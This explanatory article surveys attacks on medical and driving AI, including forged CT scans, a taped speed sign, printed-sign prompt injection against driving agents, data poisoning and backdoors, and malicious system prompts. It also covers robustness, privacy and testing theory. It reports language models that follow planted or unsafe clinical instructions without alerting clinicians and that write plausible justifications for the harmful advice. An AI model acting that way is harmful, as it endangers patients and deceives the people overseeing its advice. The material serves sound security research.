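# Adversarial manipulation, data leakage and performance degradation in medical and driving AI

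## The three kinds of failure and what a claim of trustworthiness asserts

Hospitals use artificial intelligence to read scans and advise clinicians, and carmakers use it to steer, brake and set speed. Both uses are safety-critical, meaning that an error can injure or kill. Before release, developers measure such a system on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers, and a good score is a large part of the argument for relying on it. The score can mislead in three ways. Someone may manipulate the system's inputs or its training data. Data may leak, either out of the trained model or from the test into the model's development. Performance may also fall when the system is used in conditions that differ from those of the test.

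### An altered scan and an altered sign

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, built software that adds or removes the signs of lung cancer in a CT scan, a three-dimensional image made from many X-ray slices. They hired three radiologists to diagnose 70 tampered and 30 authentic scans. The radiologists found cancer in 99% of the patients with fake tumours and no cancer in 94% of those whose real tumours the software had erased. Even after being told about the attack, they misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with erased ones. A lung cancer screening model that was state of the art at the time misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been tampered with.

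In a sense, both the radiologists and the model correctly reported whether the image in front of them showed a tumour. The failure came earlier, between the scanner and the screen, where nobody could verify that the image was unaltered. In a covert security test, Mirsky and colleagues intercepted and altered scans on a working hospital's network. They blame security policies that mostly protect the privacy of medical data and neglect its integrity.

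The road sign case differs because a human would have read the sign correctly. McAfee, a security company, put a small strip of tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign, and the camera of a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85. Beene (2020) reported in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* that the cruise control then accelerated on its own. The camera failed first by misreading the sign, and the cruise control failed next by adopting the misreading as its target speed. However, the driver had to engage cruise control first, the testers braked long before 85, and a 2020 vehicle with a newer camera did not make the error in what McAfee admits was very limited testing. McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time".

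Adversarial manipulation has not gone away. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports 97% success against sign recognition in production cars, over ten runs per scenario. The measured effect was a false sign on the car's display, not a change in speed.

### From image to diagnosis, from camera to brake

A medical image classifier receives a scan as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. Layers of arithmetic reduce the grid to a single score, using weights adjusted during training on many labelled scans, and a final function converts that score to a value between 0 and 1. People read this value as the probability of disease, which is correct only if it matches how often patients with that score are ill. For example, about 80 of every 100 patients who score 0.8 should have the disease. To turn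 the probability into a decision, someone must choose a threshold above which the system flags the scan, weighing missed disease against false alarms.

A medical language model writes its answer piece by piece, predicting each piece from all the text before it. The text it starts from has several sources. The developer supplies a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for the application, and the clinician adds a question. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component also fetches documents for the model to draw on, such as a treatment guideline or part of the patient's record. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, traces many security problems of language-model applications to this design, because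 instructions and data arrive through the same channel and text that should only inform the model can end up steering it.

In a driving system, cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings. Perception software identifies things in the recordings, such as lanes, cyclists and speed limits. Planning software uses this information to choose a path and a speed, and control software converts the choice into steering, throttle and braking. The cycle then repeats with new readings. Each stage relies on the output of the one before it, so an error in perception can affect how the car moves. Radanliev, Santos and Maple therefore argue in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (2026) that researchers should study attacks on the whole loop instead of treating the model as something that responds to one image at a time.

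Some newer experimental designs put a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, in the middle of the chain. DriveLM, one such agent, answers a series of questions about the scene, such as whether there is a pedestrian, before it chooses an action. This gives it a better chance of handling situations that no programmer foresaw. It also lets the car process written words in the scene, so a stranger can give it text input by placing writing in view of its cameras.

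### Manipulation and the threat model

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. The attacker's goal may be to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong outputs (which NIST calls an integrity violation) or extract private information. For models that generate text or images, they add a fourth goal, getting around the owner's restrictions on use.

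During use, the attacker works on the input. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, write an adversarial example as

*x*adv = *x* + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here *x* is the original image, δ is the change, and ε is the maximum size of the change, usually set too small for a person to notice. The attacker searches within that limit for the δ that moves the model's output furthest from its original value. Their example is a photograph of a robin that a classifier identified correctly with 98.23% confidence, but put in a wrong category after each pixel was changed by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255.

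Outdoors, an alteration has to work despite distance, glare and a moving camera, so it tends to be visible but innocent-looking, like the tape. For road signs, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) distinguishes hiding attacks, which make the car miss a real sign, from appearing attacks, which make it detect one that isn't there. The forged CT scan fits NIST's definition of an adversarial example, which requires only a modified input that makes the model go wrong, though it is a slightly unusual case because it fooled the humans too.

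Prompt injection is the equivalent attack on systems that read text. An attacker places text in a document or on a sign, and the model treats it as an instruction. NIST calls the injection indirect when a third party plants the text in a source that the model consults. The person harmed is then often the model's own user, such as a clinician whose assistant has summarised a doctored file. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on vehicles, using printed signs. In simulation, success rates reached 95.5% against CloudTrack, an agent that tracks objects from a drone, and 81.8% against DriveLM. On a real robotic vehicle, they reached more than 87%. Success depended on a sign's appearance as well as its wording. In one example, DriveLM correctly ignored the sign and stopped for pedestrians, but it drove on when the researchers changed the sign's look and kept its text.

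An attacker can also act earlier, by corrupting the examples a model learns from. This is called data poisoning. Crude poisoning degrades the whole model, and Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary performance metrics usually expose it. Targeted poisoning corrupts the answers only for a few chosen cases. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour tied to a trigger, such as a particular mark in an image. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, then gives the answer the attacker chose. The attacker usually needs access to both the training data, to plant the association, and a later input, to present the trigger. Because the trigger rarely appears in ordinary data, a backdoored model can get a normal score on its test.

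An attack is hard to interpret without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see the outputs, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Researchers use white-box attacks mainly to find the worst case, while black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could do. Burbano and colleagues specify an attacker who wants the vehicle off its intended course and can show it a sign, but can't touch it or break into its camera. This attacker knows the task and the system prompt but not the model's weights. Assuming knowledge of the system prompt is generous to the attacker, though system prompts do leak. The attacker in the CT study needed no knowledge of any diagnostic model, but did need access to the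 hospital's network. It would be a mistake to compare the two studies' success rates as if they measured the same danger.

### Two things called data leakage

Privacy researchers and statisticians both speak of data leakage and mean nearly opposite things by it.

Privacy leakage is information about people in the training data that somebody can recover from a model, or from the updates that hospitals exchange when they train one jointly. Membership inference is the most basic version: the attacker works out whether a given person's record helped to train the model. That may sound harmless. But if the developers trained it only on patients of one cancer clinic, membership gives away the diagnosis. (Vassilev and colleagues use a broader heading, "privacy compromise", which also takes in theft of the model's weights and of documents that a language model reads while it works.)

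Evaluation leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during development. Suppose a patient has two chest X-rays, one in the training set and the other in the test set. The model can then classify the test X-ray correctly by recognising the patient, regardless of what it has learned about the disease. This leakage is usually unintentional, and it inflates the model's score even if no private information is exposed. Privacy leakage harms patients by exposing their information, and can occur when the score is accurate.

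### When conditions change without an attack

NIST's taxonomy is limited to attacks, so it leaves out many of the ways a system can fail. It excludes plain inaccuracy, and it leaves attacks on the computers around a model to conventional cybersecurity.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use, such as images from a new scanner, an older population of patients, or snow in a city where the test fleet drove only in sunshine. Performance degradation is a fall in accuracy or safety in use from the level the developers measured before release. The two are different, though people often confuse them. A shift may do no harm, and performance can degrade for other reasons, such as a faulty software update or staff using the tool for patients it was not meant for.

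External interference is disruption from outside the model, such as jammed positioning signals, a power cut or a cyberattack that takes down a hospital's network. Mirsky and colleagues mention attacks in 2018 that interrupted medical services at clinics and hospitals. The categories can combine, as in their own attack, where the intruder first breaks into the network and then manipulates the model's input.

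### What the scores measure

A made-up example with eight scans illustrates the standard measures. Four scans come from ill patients and four from healthy ones, and the model flags any scan with a score of 0.5 or more. An attacker then alters the three scans that the model correctly flagged, trying to make it miss the disease.

| Patient | Score | Flagged? | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
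| Ill | 0.92 | yes | 0.41 |
| Ill | 0.81 | yes | 0.62 |
| Ill | 0.64 | yes | 0.18 |
| Ill | 0.35 | no | not attacked |
| Healthy | 0.58 | yes | not attacked |
| Healthy | 0.40 | no | not attacked |
| Healthy | 0.22 | no | not attacked |
| Healthy | 0.08 | no | not attacked |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the system flags, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag, also 75%. Both depend on the threshold. At 0.3, the system would flag all four ill patients, but specificity would drop to 50%.

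AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on any one threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The patients in the table form 16 such pairs, and the ill patient scores higher in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 14/16, or about 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. A high AUROC therefore means that the scores rank patients well, even if the chosen threshold is a poor one.

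The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. Two of the three altered scans fell below 0.5, so the rate is 67%, and sensitivity dropped from 75% to 25%. The rate depends on which attempts are counted, so the denominator is worth checking whenever a paper reports it. If the attacker had also targeted the fourth ill patient, whom the model was already missing, and left the score unchanged, the rate would have risen to 75% without reducing sensitivity further.

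The share of a model's flags that are correct also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 people, of whom 10 are ill. It flags 9 of the ill and 99 of the healthy, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity is correct in nine flags out of ten.

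### Reliability and trustworthiness

Reliability means doing the intended task correctly at a stated rate under stated conditions. Trustworthiness means deserving to be relied on, and philosophers and regulators disagree about whether that requires more than reliability.

Manipulation undermines the conditions on which a claim of reliability depends. A test set samples cases that nobody chose to be hard, whereas an attacker searches for inputs on which the model fails, so a model that scores 99% on the test may still fail nearly every time it is attacked. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse against attacks. Distribution shift and external interference also undermine these conditions, even though nobody is targeting the model. A backdoor is worse because the claim may hold under every condition the developers stated, while the trigger is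 a condition they had no reason to consider.

Evaluation leakage makes the measured success rate too high from the start, even if the conditions are just as described. With performance degradation, the rate may have been right once but no longer is, so a rate reported without a date is less informative than it seems.

A model can leak private data while performing exactly as advertised, in exactly the settings advertised. For example, a hospital could release a reliable model that lets an outsider discover whose records were used to develop it. The leak breaches a duty to those people, many of whom will never be treated using the model. Anyone who equates trustworthiness with reliability would have to call this model trustworthy, but in NIST's account trustworthiness depends on all of a system's attributes, including privacy and fairness. Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may be impossible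 to maximise all of these attributes at once.

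## What mathematics says about fooling, leaking and shifting data

A claim of reliability holds under stated conditions, and mathematics can predict some of what happens when those conditions fail. It can explain why changes too small to see can flip a diagnosis. It can also put limits on how much an attacker can learn about a patient from a trained model, and on how far accuracy can fall at a new hospital. Each result depends on assumptions, which matter at least as much as the formula when it is applied to a real scanner or car.

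### Many tiny changes in one direction

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker decreases every input with a positive weight and increases every input with a negative weight, each by ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the score then falls by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average absolute value of the weights and *n* is the number of inputs. In a larger image, the attacker can therefore combine more changes without making any one of them more visible.

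For example, a 224 by 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose each has a weight of size 0.001, and an attacker moves each by 2/255 of the brightness range to lower the score, a change nobody would notice. The score falls by 150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255, or about 1.18. A standard classifier converts a score *s* into a probability as 1/(1 + e^−s), so a probability of 0.60 corresponds to a score of 0.405. The attack lowers the score to about −0.775 and the probability to about 0.32. If the threshold is 0.5, the system now labels the scan healthy instead of flagging it.

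Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of them cancel, and the typical net shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Here that shift is about 0.003, which leaves the probability at 0.60. The attacker's changes produce a shift nearly 400 times as large, so a system that copes well with grainy images may still be easy to attack.

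Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range left the digits readable but raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. One of their neural networks misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Adding random noise to its training images was a poor defence, leaving the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on adversarial images lowered it to 17.9%.

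Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. Many networks are made of flat pieces joined at bends, and on a strict linear account, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they did not, and that there were more bends in the attack direction than in random directions. This refutes the strict account but weakens the arithmetic above less, since a score can bend many times and still fall far.

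### Fragile features or ordinary errors

The linear account doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit so easily. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) answered that the weights follow real patterns in the data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the right label, and robust if it still does after an attacker makes the worst permitted change. Some features are useful but not robust, and training for accuracy rewards a model for using them even though people can't see them.

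"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes two experiments. In the main one, the researchers altered ordinary images slightly so that a standard model put each in a different class, then relabelled each image with that wrong class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. A new model trained only on this set still got good accuracy on normal, correctly labelled test images, so it must have learned something about cats from the invisible alterations. In the second experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust model used, and ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust model.

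If this is right, it also explains why an attack built on one model often works on another. Two models trained on similar data learn the same fragile features, so an attacker could develop the attack on a similar model of their own. But Ilyas and colleagues concede that attacks may have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which use no fragile features and look more like flaws in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are. If they were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

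A rival explanation is that adversarial examples result from ordinary test error in spaces with many dimensions, with no need for special features. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new random points. A deliberate search still found mistakes, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the nearest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

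They also proved that if a model makes even a few errors on the inner sphere, points on that sphere must, on average, be close to one. If the model's accuracy is *p* in *n* dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*n*. Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the average distance is therefore no more than about 0.10. The theorem still allows a model to have no errors at all. A simpler network, better suited to spheres, learned the boundary perfectly from the same amount of data, so an attacker had no errors to find.

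*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) found a relationship similar to the one for spheres in real image classifiers. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each of the 3,072 numbers in a small image, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original. If a linear model gets 1% of such copies wrong, its nearest error is only 0.23 from the original. Ford and colleagues measured the error rate on noisy copies and the distance to the nearest error they could find in neural networks, and most images came close to the linear prediction. For one photograph, the predicted distance was 0.246 and the attack found an error at 0.189. On this view, a model that sometimes fails on noisy images should also have errors close to the original images, and making it handle noise better should also make it harder to attack.

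These accounts are compatible because Ford and colleagues explain how close the errors are, given that the model makes some, while Ilyas and colleagues explain why a model makes them at all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on deep learning theory, concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably doesn't fully explain practical adversarial examples, partly because real data has more structure than a uniform sphere.

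### Must a robust model be less accurate?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which robustness and accuracy must conflict. Each case has one strong feature, which gives the right answer 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Suppose 10,000 weak features each lean towards the right answer by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Each is nearly worthless alone, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can move each weak feature by 0.06 can reverse the lean, making the average wrong more than 99% of the time.

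A cleverer classifier cannot avoid this problem either. Suppose the strong feature is wrong in 5 of 100 typical cases. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes only one mistake, so in at least four of those 5 cases it must follow the weak features over the strong one. Now the attacker reverses the weak features in the other 95 cases. The classifier cannot tell these from the earlier conflicts, so it again follows the weak features at least four times in five, and this time it is wrong. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be 95% accurate with or without the attack.

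The proof assumes an imperfect strong feature and an attacker who can shift every weak feature by at least twice its average lean. Under those conditions, more training data doesn't help. Whether real images resemble this task is an empirical question, and *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that common benchmarks do not. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the two most similar training images from different classes differ by 0.212 at the pixel value where they differ most. Attackers in these experiments can usually change each pixel value by at most 0.031. A classifier that assigned each image to the class with the nearest member would therefore be both accurate and robust, and Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for failing to find one.

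Their proof that such a classifier exists assumes that someone knows every image in each class, which is a big assumption. Almost any two photographs differ a lot at some pixel, but that doesn't help a learner identify which differences matter. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that still work on new data, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data. Medicine has a further problem that clean benchmarks lack, since two lesions can look alike on a scan even though one is benign and the other, in a different patient, is malignant.

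### A guarantee with a radius

Many defences have worked only until someone designed a better attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offered a proof instead. Their method makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top answer has probability *p*A and the runner-up has probability *p*B, then no change shorter than

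*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

can alter the result. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius *R* is about 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues calculated the largest possible change over all classifiers with the same vote shares for the original image, and found that a linear classifier produces it. *R* is the distance at which that worst case would produce a tie. They therefore don't need to know how the classifier works inside. They estimate the vote shares by sampling, so the guarantee has a small, chosen chance of being wrong.

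On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they reported these results:

| Radius | Images with a correct answer guaranteed within the radius | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each. The attack in the worked example changes each of 150,528 inputs by 2/255. This change is invisible, but its length is about 3.04, slightly more than the largest radius in the table, so these guarantees don't cover it.

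A sticker easily exceeds these certified radii. If it covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value by 100 steps out of 255, the change has a length of about 13.6. A small turn of the camera can also alter nearly every pixel. Certification with Gaussian noise covers only a ball around the image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later methods that certify other shapes, but someone still has to specify the shape before an attack.

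Text is an even harder case. The printed signs that Burbano and colleagues showed to driving agents worked through their wording and appearance, and pixel distance measures neither. Two sentences with opposite meanings may differ by only a few strokes. A radius also doesn't help with the forged CT scans, in which the image really did show a tumour, because the certificate guarantees that nearby images get the same answer, not that the image belongs to the patient.

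### How much a model can reveal about one patient

Privacy has a guarantee of a different kind, which limits every possible attack on a person's membership in the training data. It applies to a training procedure that includes randomness, usually noise added to the model's updates. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) gives the standard definition. A procedure *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *S* and *S*′ that differ in one record, and for any set *O* of possible results,

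Pr[*M*(*S*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*S*′) ∈ *O*] + δ.

Here ε is the privacy budget, unrelated to the limit on pixel changes above, and δ is a small extra allowance. When ε is small, the procedure would produce much the same model with or without the patient's record.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let *S* contain the patient's record and *S*′ lack it. Any attack amounts to a rule that answers "member" for some set of results, and we can call that set *O*. The left-hand probability is then the true-positive rate (TPR), the chance of naming a real member. The right-hand probability is the false-positive rate (FPR), the chance of naming someone who wasn't in the data. Therefore

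TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ,

which is the form that *That which we call private* (2019) uses.

Suppose an attacker accepts an FPR of only 0.1%. Ignoring δ, the limit on the TPR is 0.27% when ε = 1. Among 10,000 members and 10,000 outsiders, such an attack would wrongly name about 10 outsiders and correctly name at most 27 members. The limit rises to 5.5% when ε = 4. When ε = 8, the formula gives 298%, which is no restriction because the TPR cannot exceed 100%. Applying the definition with the two datasets swapped gives a second limit of about 99.97%. A model can thus be differentially private in the formal sense and have almost no proven protection against this attack.

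The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If it covers single scans and a patient contributed three, the definition must be applied three times, and e^ε becomes e^(3ε). At ε = 1, the limit rises from 0.27% to about 2%.

An attack can test the claimed budget. Ignoring δ and sampling error, if an attack reaches a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 0.1%, then ε must be at least ln(50), or about 3.9. But *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that attacks provide only a lower bound. A weak result may mean that the model is private or that the attacker was not very good.

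Recent papers keep the inequality and work on how to interpret it. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) presents the budget as a limit on any statistical test of membership, and points to research that translates budgets into the success rates of practical attacks. That would help a hospital, because a large ε guarantees little but may still stop known attacks. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) uses the same logic to prove that if an attack scores members much higher on average than outsiders, the procedure cannot satisfy differential privacy with a small ε. These results do not determine how much the added noise reduces accuracy, which has to be measured in experiments.

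### Error in a new hospital or city

For distribution shift, the best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They compared a source, where the training data come from, with a target, where people use the model. In the notation of *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), slightly simplified, any classifier *h* of the kind under consideration satisfies

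target error(*h*) ≤ source error(*h*) + ½ *d*(*S*, *T*) + λ.

The source error is the share of mistakes on data like the training data. The divergence *d* measures the difference between source and target data that this kind of classifier can detect. Two classifiers may disagree more often on one than on the other, and half of *d* is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier of this kind could achieve. If the source error is 5%, the largest gap is 10 percentage points and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

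This is an upper bound, and the actual error may be no worse than before. Developers can estimate *d* from unlabelled images, although *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) warns that finding the largest gap may be hard in practice. The λ term becomes large when the relationship between image and diagnosis changes, for instance because the new hospital defines the disease differently. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring λ usually takes some labelled data from the target. It also quotes Ben-David's conclusion that when λ is large, training on the source alone offers no hope of a good target classifier. The hospital would therefore usually have to check some of its own diagnoses before using the bound, and it could use those diagnoses to measure the model's error directly.

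*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) connects this problem to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It argues that in both cases models gain accuracy from shortcuts that hold only in the setting that produced the data, and that they should instead rely on features that cause the outcome. This explanation seems right to me for many shifts, but the proposed remedy fits medicine awkwardly, because the tumour causes the bright spot on the scan, not the other way round.

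### What a clean test record proves

If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives almost exactly 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 300 scans without an error, the error rate could still be about 1%.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. Their benchmark was the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an engineering news article on the report. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.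 One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

The calculation assumes that every mile comes from the same distribution and is driven with the same software. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, calls this assumption "invariance of everything" but finds it useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is too optimistic. The contributor studies how much the miles add to the confidence engineers had before testing, which is closer to how people develop cars.

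Changed conditions can greatly weaken the evidence. If 1% of the 275 million miles were in snow, the record includes only 2.75 million snowy miles, and the upper limit for snow is about 109 deaths per 100 million miles, a hundred times the benchmark. A fleet that moved to a snowy city would start with that limit. A software update raises a similar doubt about whether all the earlier miles still count as evidence.

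The inference fails against an attacker, because the attacker chooses the trial. Gilmer and colleagues' network made no errors on 20 million random points, which by the 3/*n* rule puts its error rate below about 1 in 7 million. That limit was valid for random points, but a search still found an error close to a typical point. Testing more random points would not have protected the network from that search.

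*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* notes that calculating the exact failure rate under attack is NP-hard for neural networks, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Researchers can run attacks to get an upper bound on a model's robustness, or compute certificates to get a lower bound, but the gap between the two may be wide. For a car, theorems about the classifier also don't cover whether a wrong answer leads to an injury.

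## Laboratory attacks on medical AI

The theorems explain why an attacker can usually find a misclassified image close to an ordinary one. Researchers have to run attacks to learn which ones work on medical systems and what access they require. The early experiments targeted image classifiers. Most of the recent ones target language models, which an attacker can influence with ordinary sentences instead of calculated changes to pixels.

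### Altered images and reasons to alter them

In a 2018 preprint and in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019), Finlayson and colleagues argued for taking the threat seriously. They attacked classifiers that detected disease in retinal photographs, chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. Tiny changes to many pixels, each in the right direction, could add up to reverse a diagnosis. They also described a motive for such attacks, which most papers on adversarial examples did not. Large sums of money depend on what a medical image shows, so if an insurer uses an algorithm to approve claims, a dishonest clinic can profit by altering an image until the algorithm detects disease.

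Mirsky and colleagues forged CT scans that deceived both radiologists and software. The set also included authentic scans as a control, because a radiologist who distrusted every scan would otherwise have seemed good at spotting forgeries. Warning the radiologists about the attack lowered their error rate by 39 percentage points for patients whose scans had tumours added, but by only 7 points for those whose tumours had been erased. One likely reason is that a suspicious radiologist can examine an added tumour, whereas erasing a tumour leaves tissue that looks healthy.

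### Instructions and falsehoods in the input

Unlike an ordinary image classifier, a vision-language model can read writing on a scan. Clusmann and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, placed instructions in medical images and got several leading models of the time to give harmful answers. Some of the instructions were hard for a person to notice. The attacker must be able to alter the image or other input the model reads with it, but doesn't need to know the model's weights.

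A false statement can manipulate a model as effectively as an instruction can. Medical Economics (2025) reported on a test at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, in which six language models repeated or elaborated on invented diseases, laboratory values and clinical signs. Without precautions, they did so in up to 83% of simulated cases, and a cautionary prompt reduced the rate. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a later study of false advice in clinical notes. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, concluded that how a claim is written affects the models more than whether it is correct. A model could therefore accept a fabricated recommendation as standard care if it is written like a discharge note.

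In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker more control. For example, an attacker at an outside company could write instructions that the company's application adds to whatever a clinician types, without the clinician seeing them. The researchers tested eight models on 200 discharge notes from intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. For each patient, a model had to say whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which diagnostic tests to order. For comparison, every model also answered the same questions without the malicious instructions.

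GPT-4o recommended the vaccine for 88% of patients in the control condition and 6% under attack. It proposed a dangerous drug combination for 1% of patients normally and 61% under attack, and its rate of MRI recommendations rose from 30% to 94%. GPT-4 changed in the same direction. The models also wrote plausible justifications for their answers, which would make the errors harder to spot. Yang and colleagues found manipulated answers that recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

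The specialist medical model PMC-Llama 13B resisted the malicious instructions fairly well, but not because of its medical training. Yang and colleagues found that it was bad at following instructions of any kind. The attack's success also depended on the case summaries. The attack on vaccine advice had only limited success on a second set of summaries. Many of these described completed treatment, and GPT-4 tended not to invent complications from the vaccine.

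The experiment shows that the models would carry out dangerous standing instructions without refusing or alerting the clinician. These instructions were in the system prompt, where developers are supposed to put them, so in one sense the models worked as designed. This differs from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in material the model reads, such as a patient's record. Yang and colleagues recommend making every prompt visible to users, which would at least let a suspicious clinician check it.

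### Unsafe orders and a short reminder

A model may also get an unsafe instruction from an authorized user, such as a senior doctor in a hurry. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tested how 20 language models respond to such instructions. The experiment is relevant to prompt injection, even though it involves no break-in, because a planted instruction does harm only if the model follows it.

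The researchers wrote short hospital scenarios in which someone asks for an unsafe action, such as proceeding without consent, ignoring an allergy alert or falsifying a record. They also added contradictory requests to 100 real discharge recommendations from a hospital database. For example, one recommendation included blood tests and a follow-up visit, and the added request was to skip both to reduce workload. The model chose among four actions, two of them unsafe.

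Some prompts added social pressure, such as an order from a superior or a promise that the model would not be held responsible. This pressure was modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. The control prompts presented the same case without pressure. The researchers ran every version with and without a short reminder to verify or escalate anything that conflicted with safety.

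The models made potentially harmful choices in 16.6% of outputs without the reminder and 10.1% with it. These averages hide a big difference between the two kinds of case:

| Cases | Harmful choices without reminder | Harmful choices with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Real discharge recommendations | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All | 16.6% | 10.1% |

In an article on the version that *Communications Medicine* published in September 2026, Market Business News reports that the reminder helped 19 of the 20 models. It describes all 20 as open-weight, meaning that anyone can obtain their parameters, but according to the preprint, some were proprietary.

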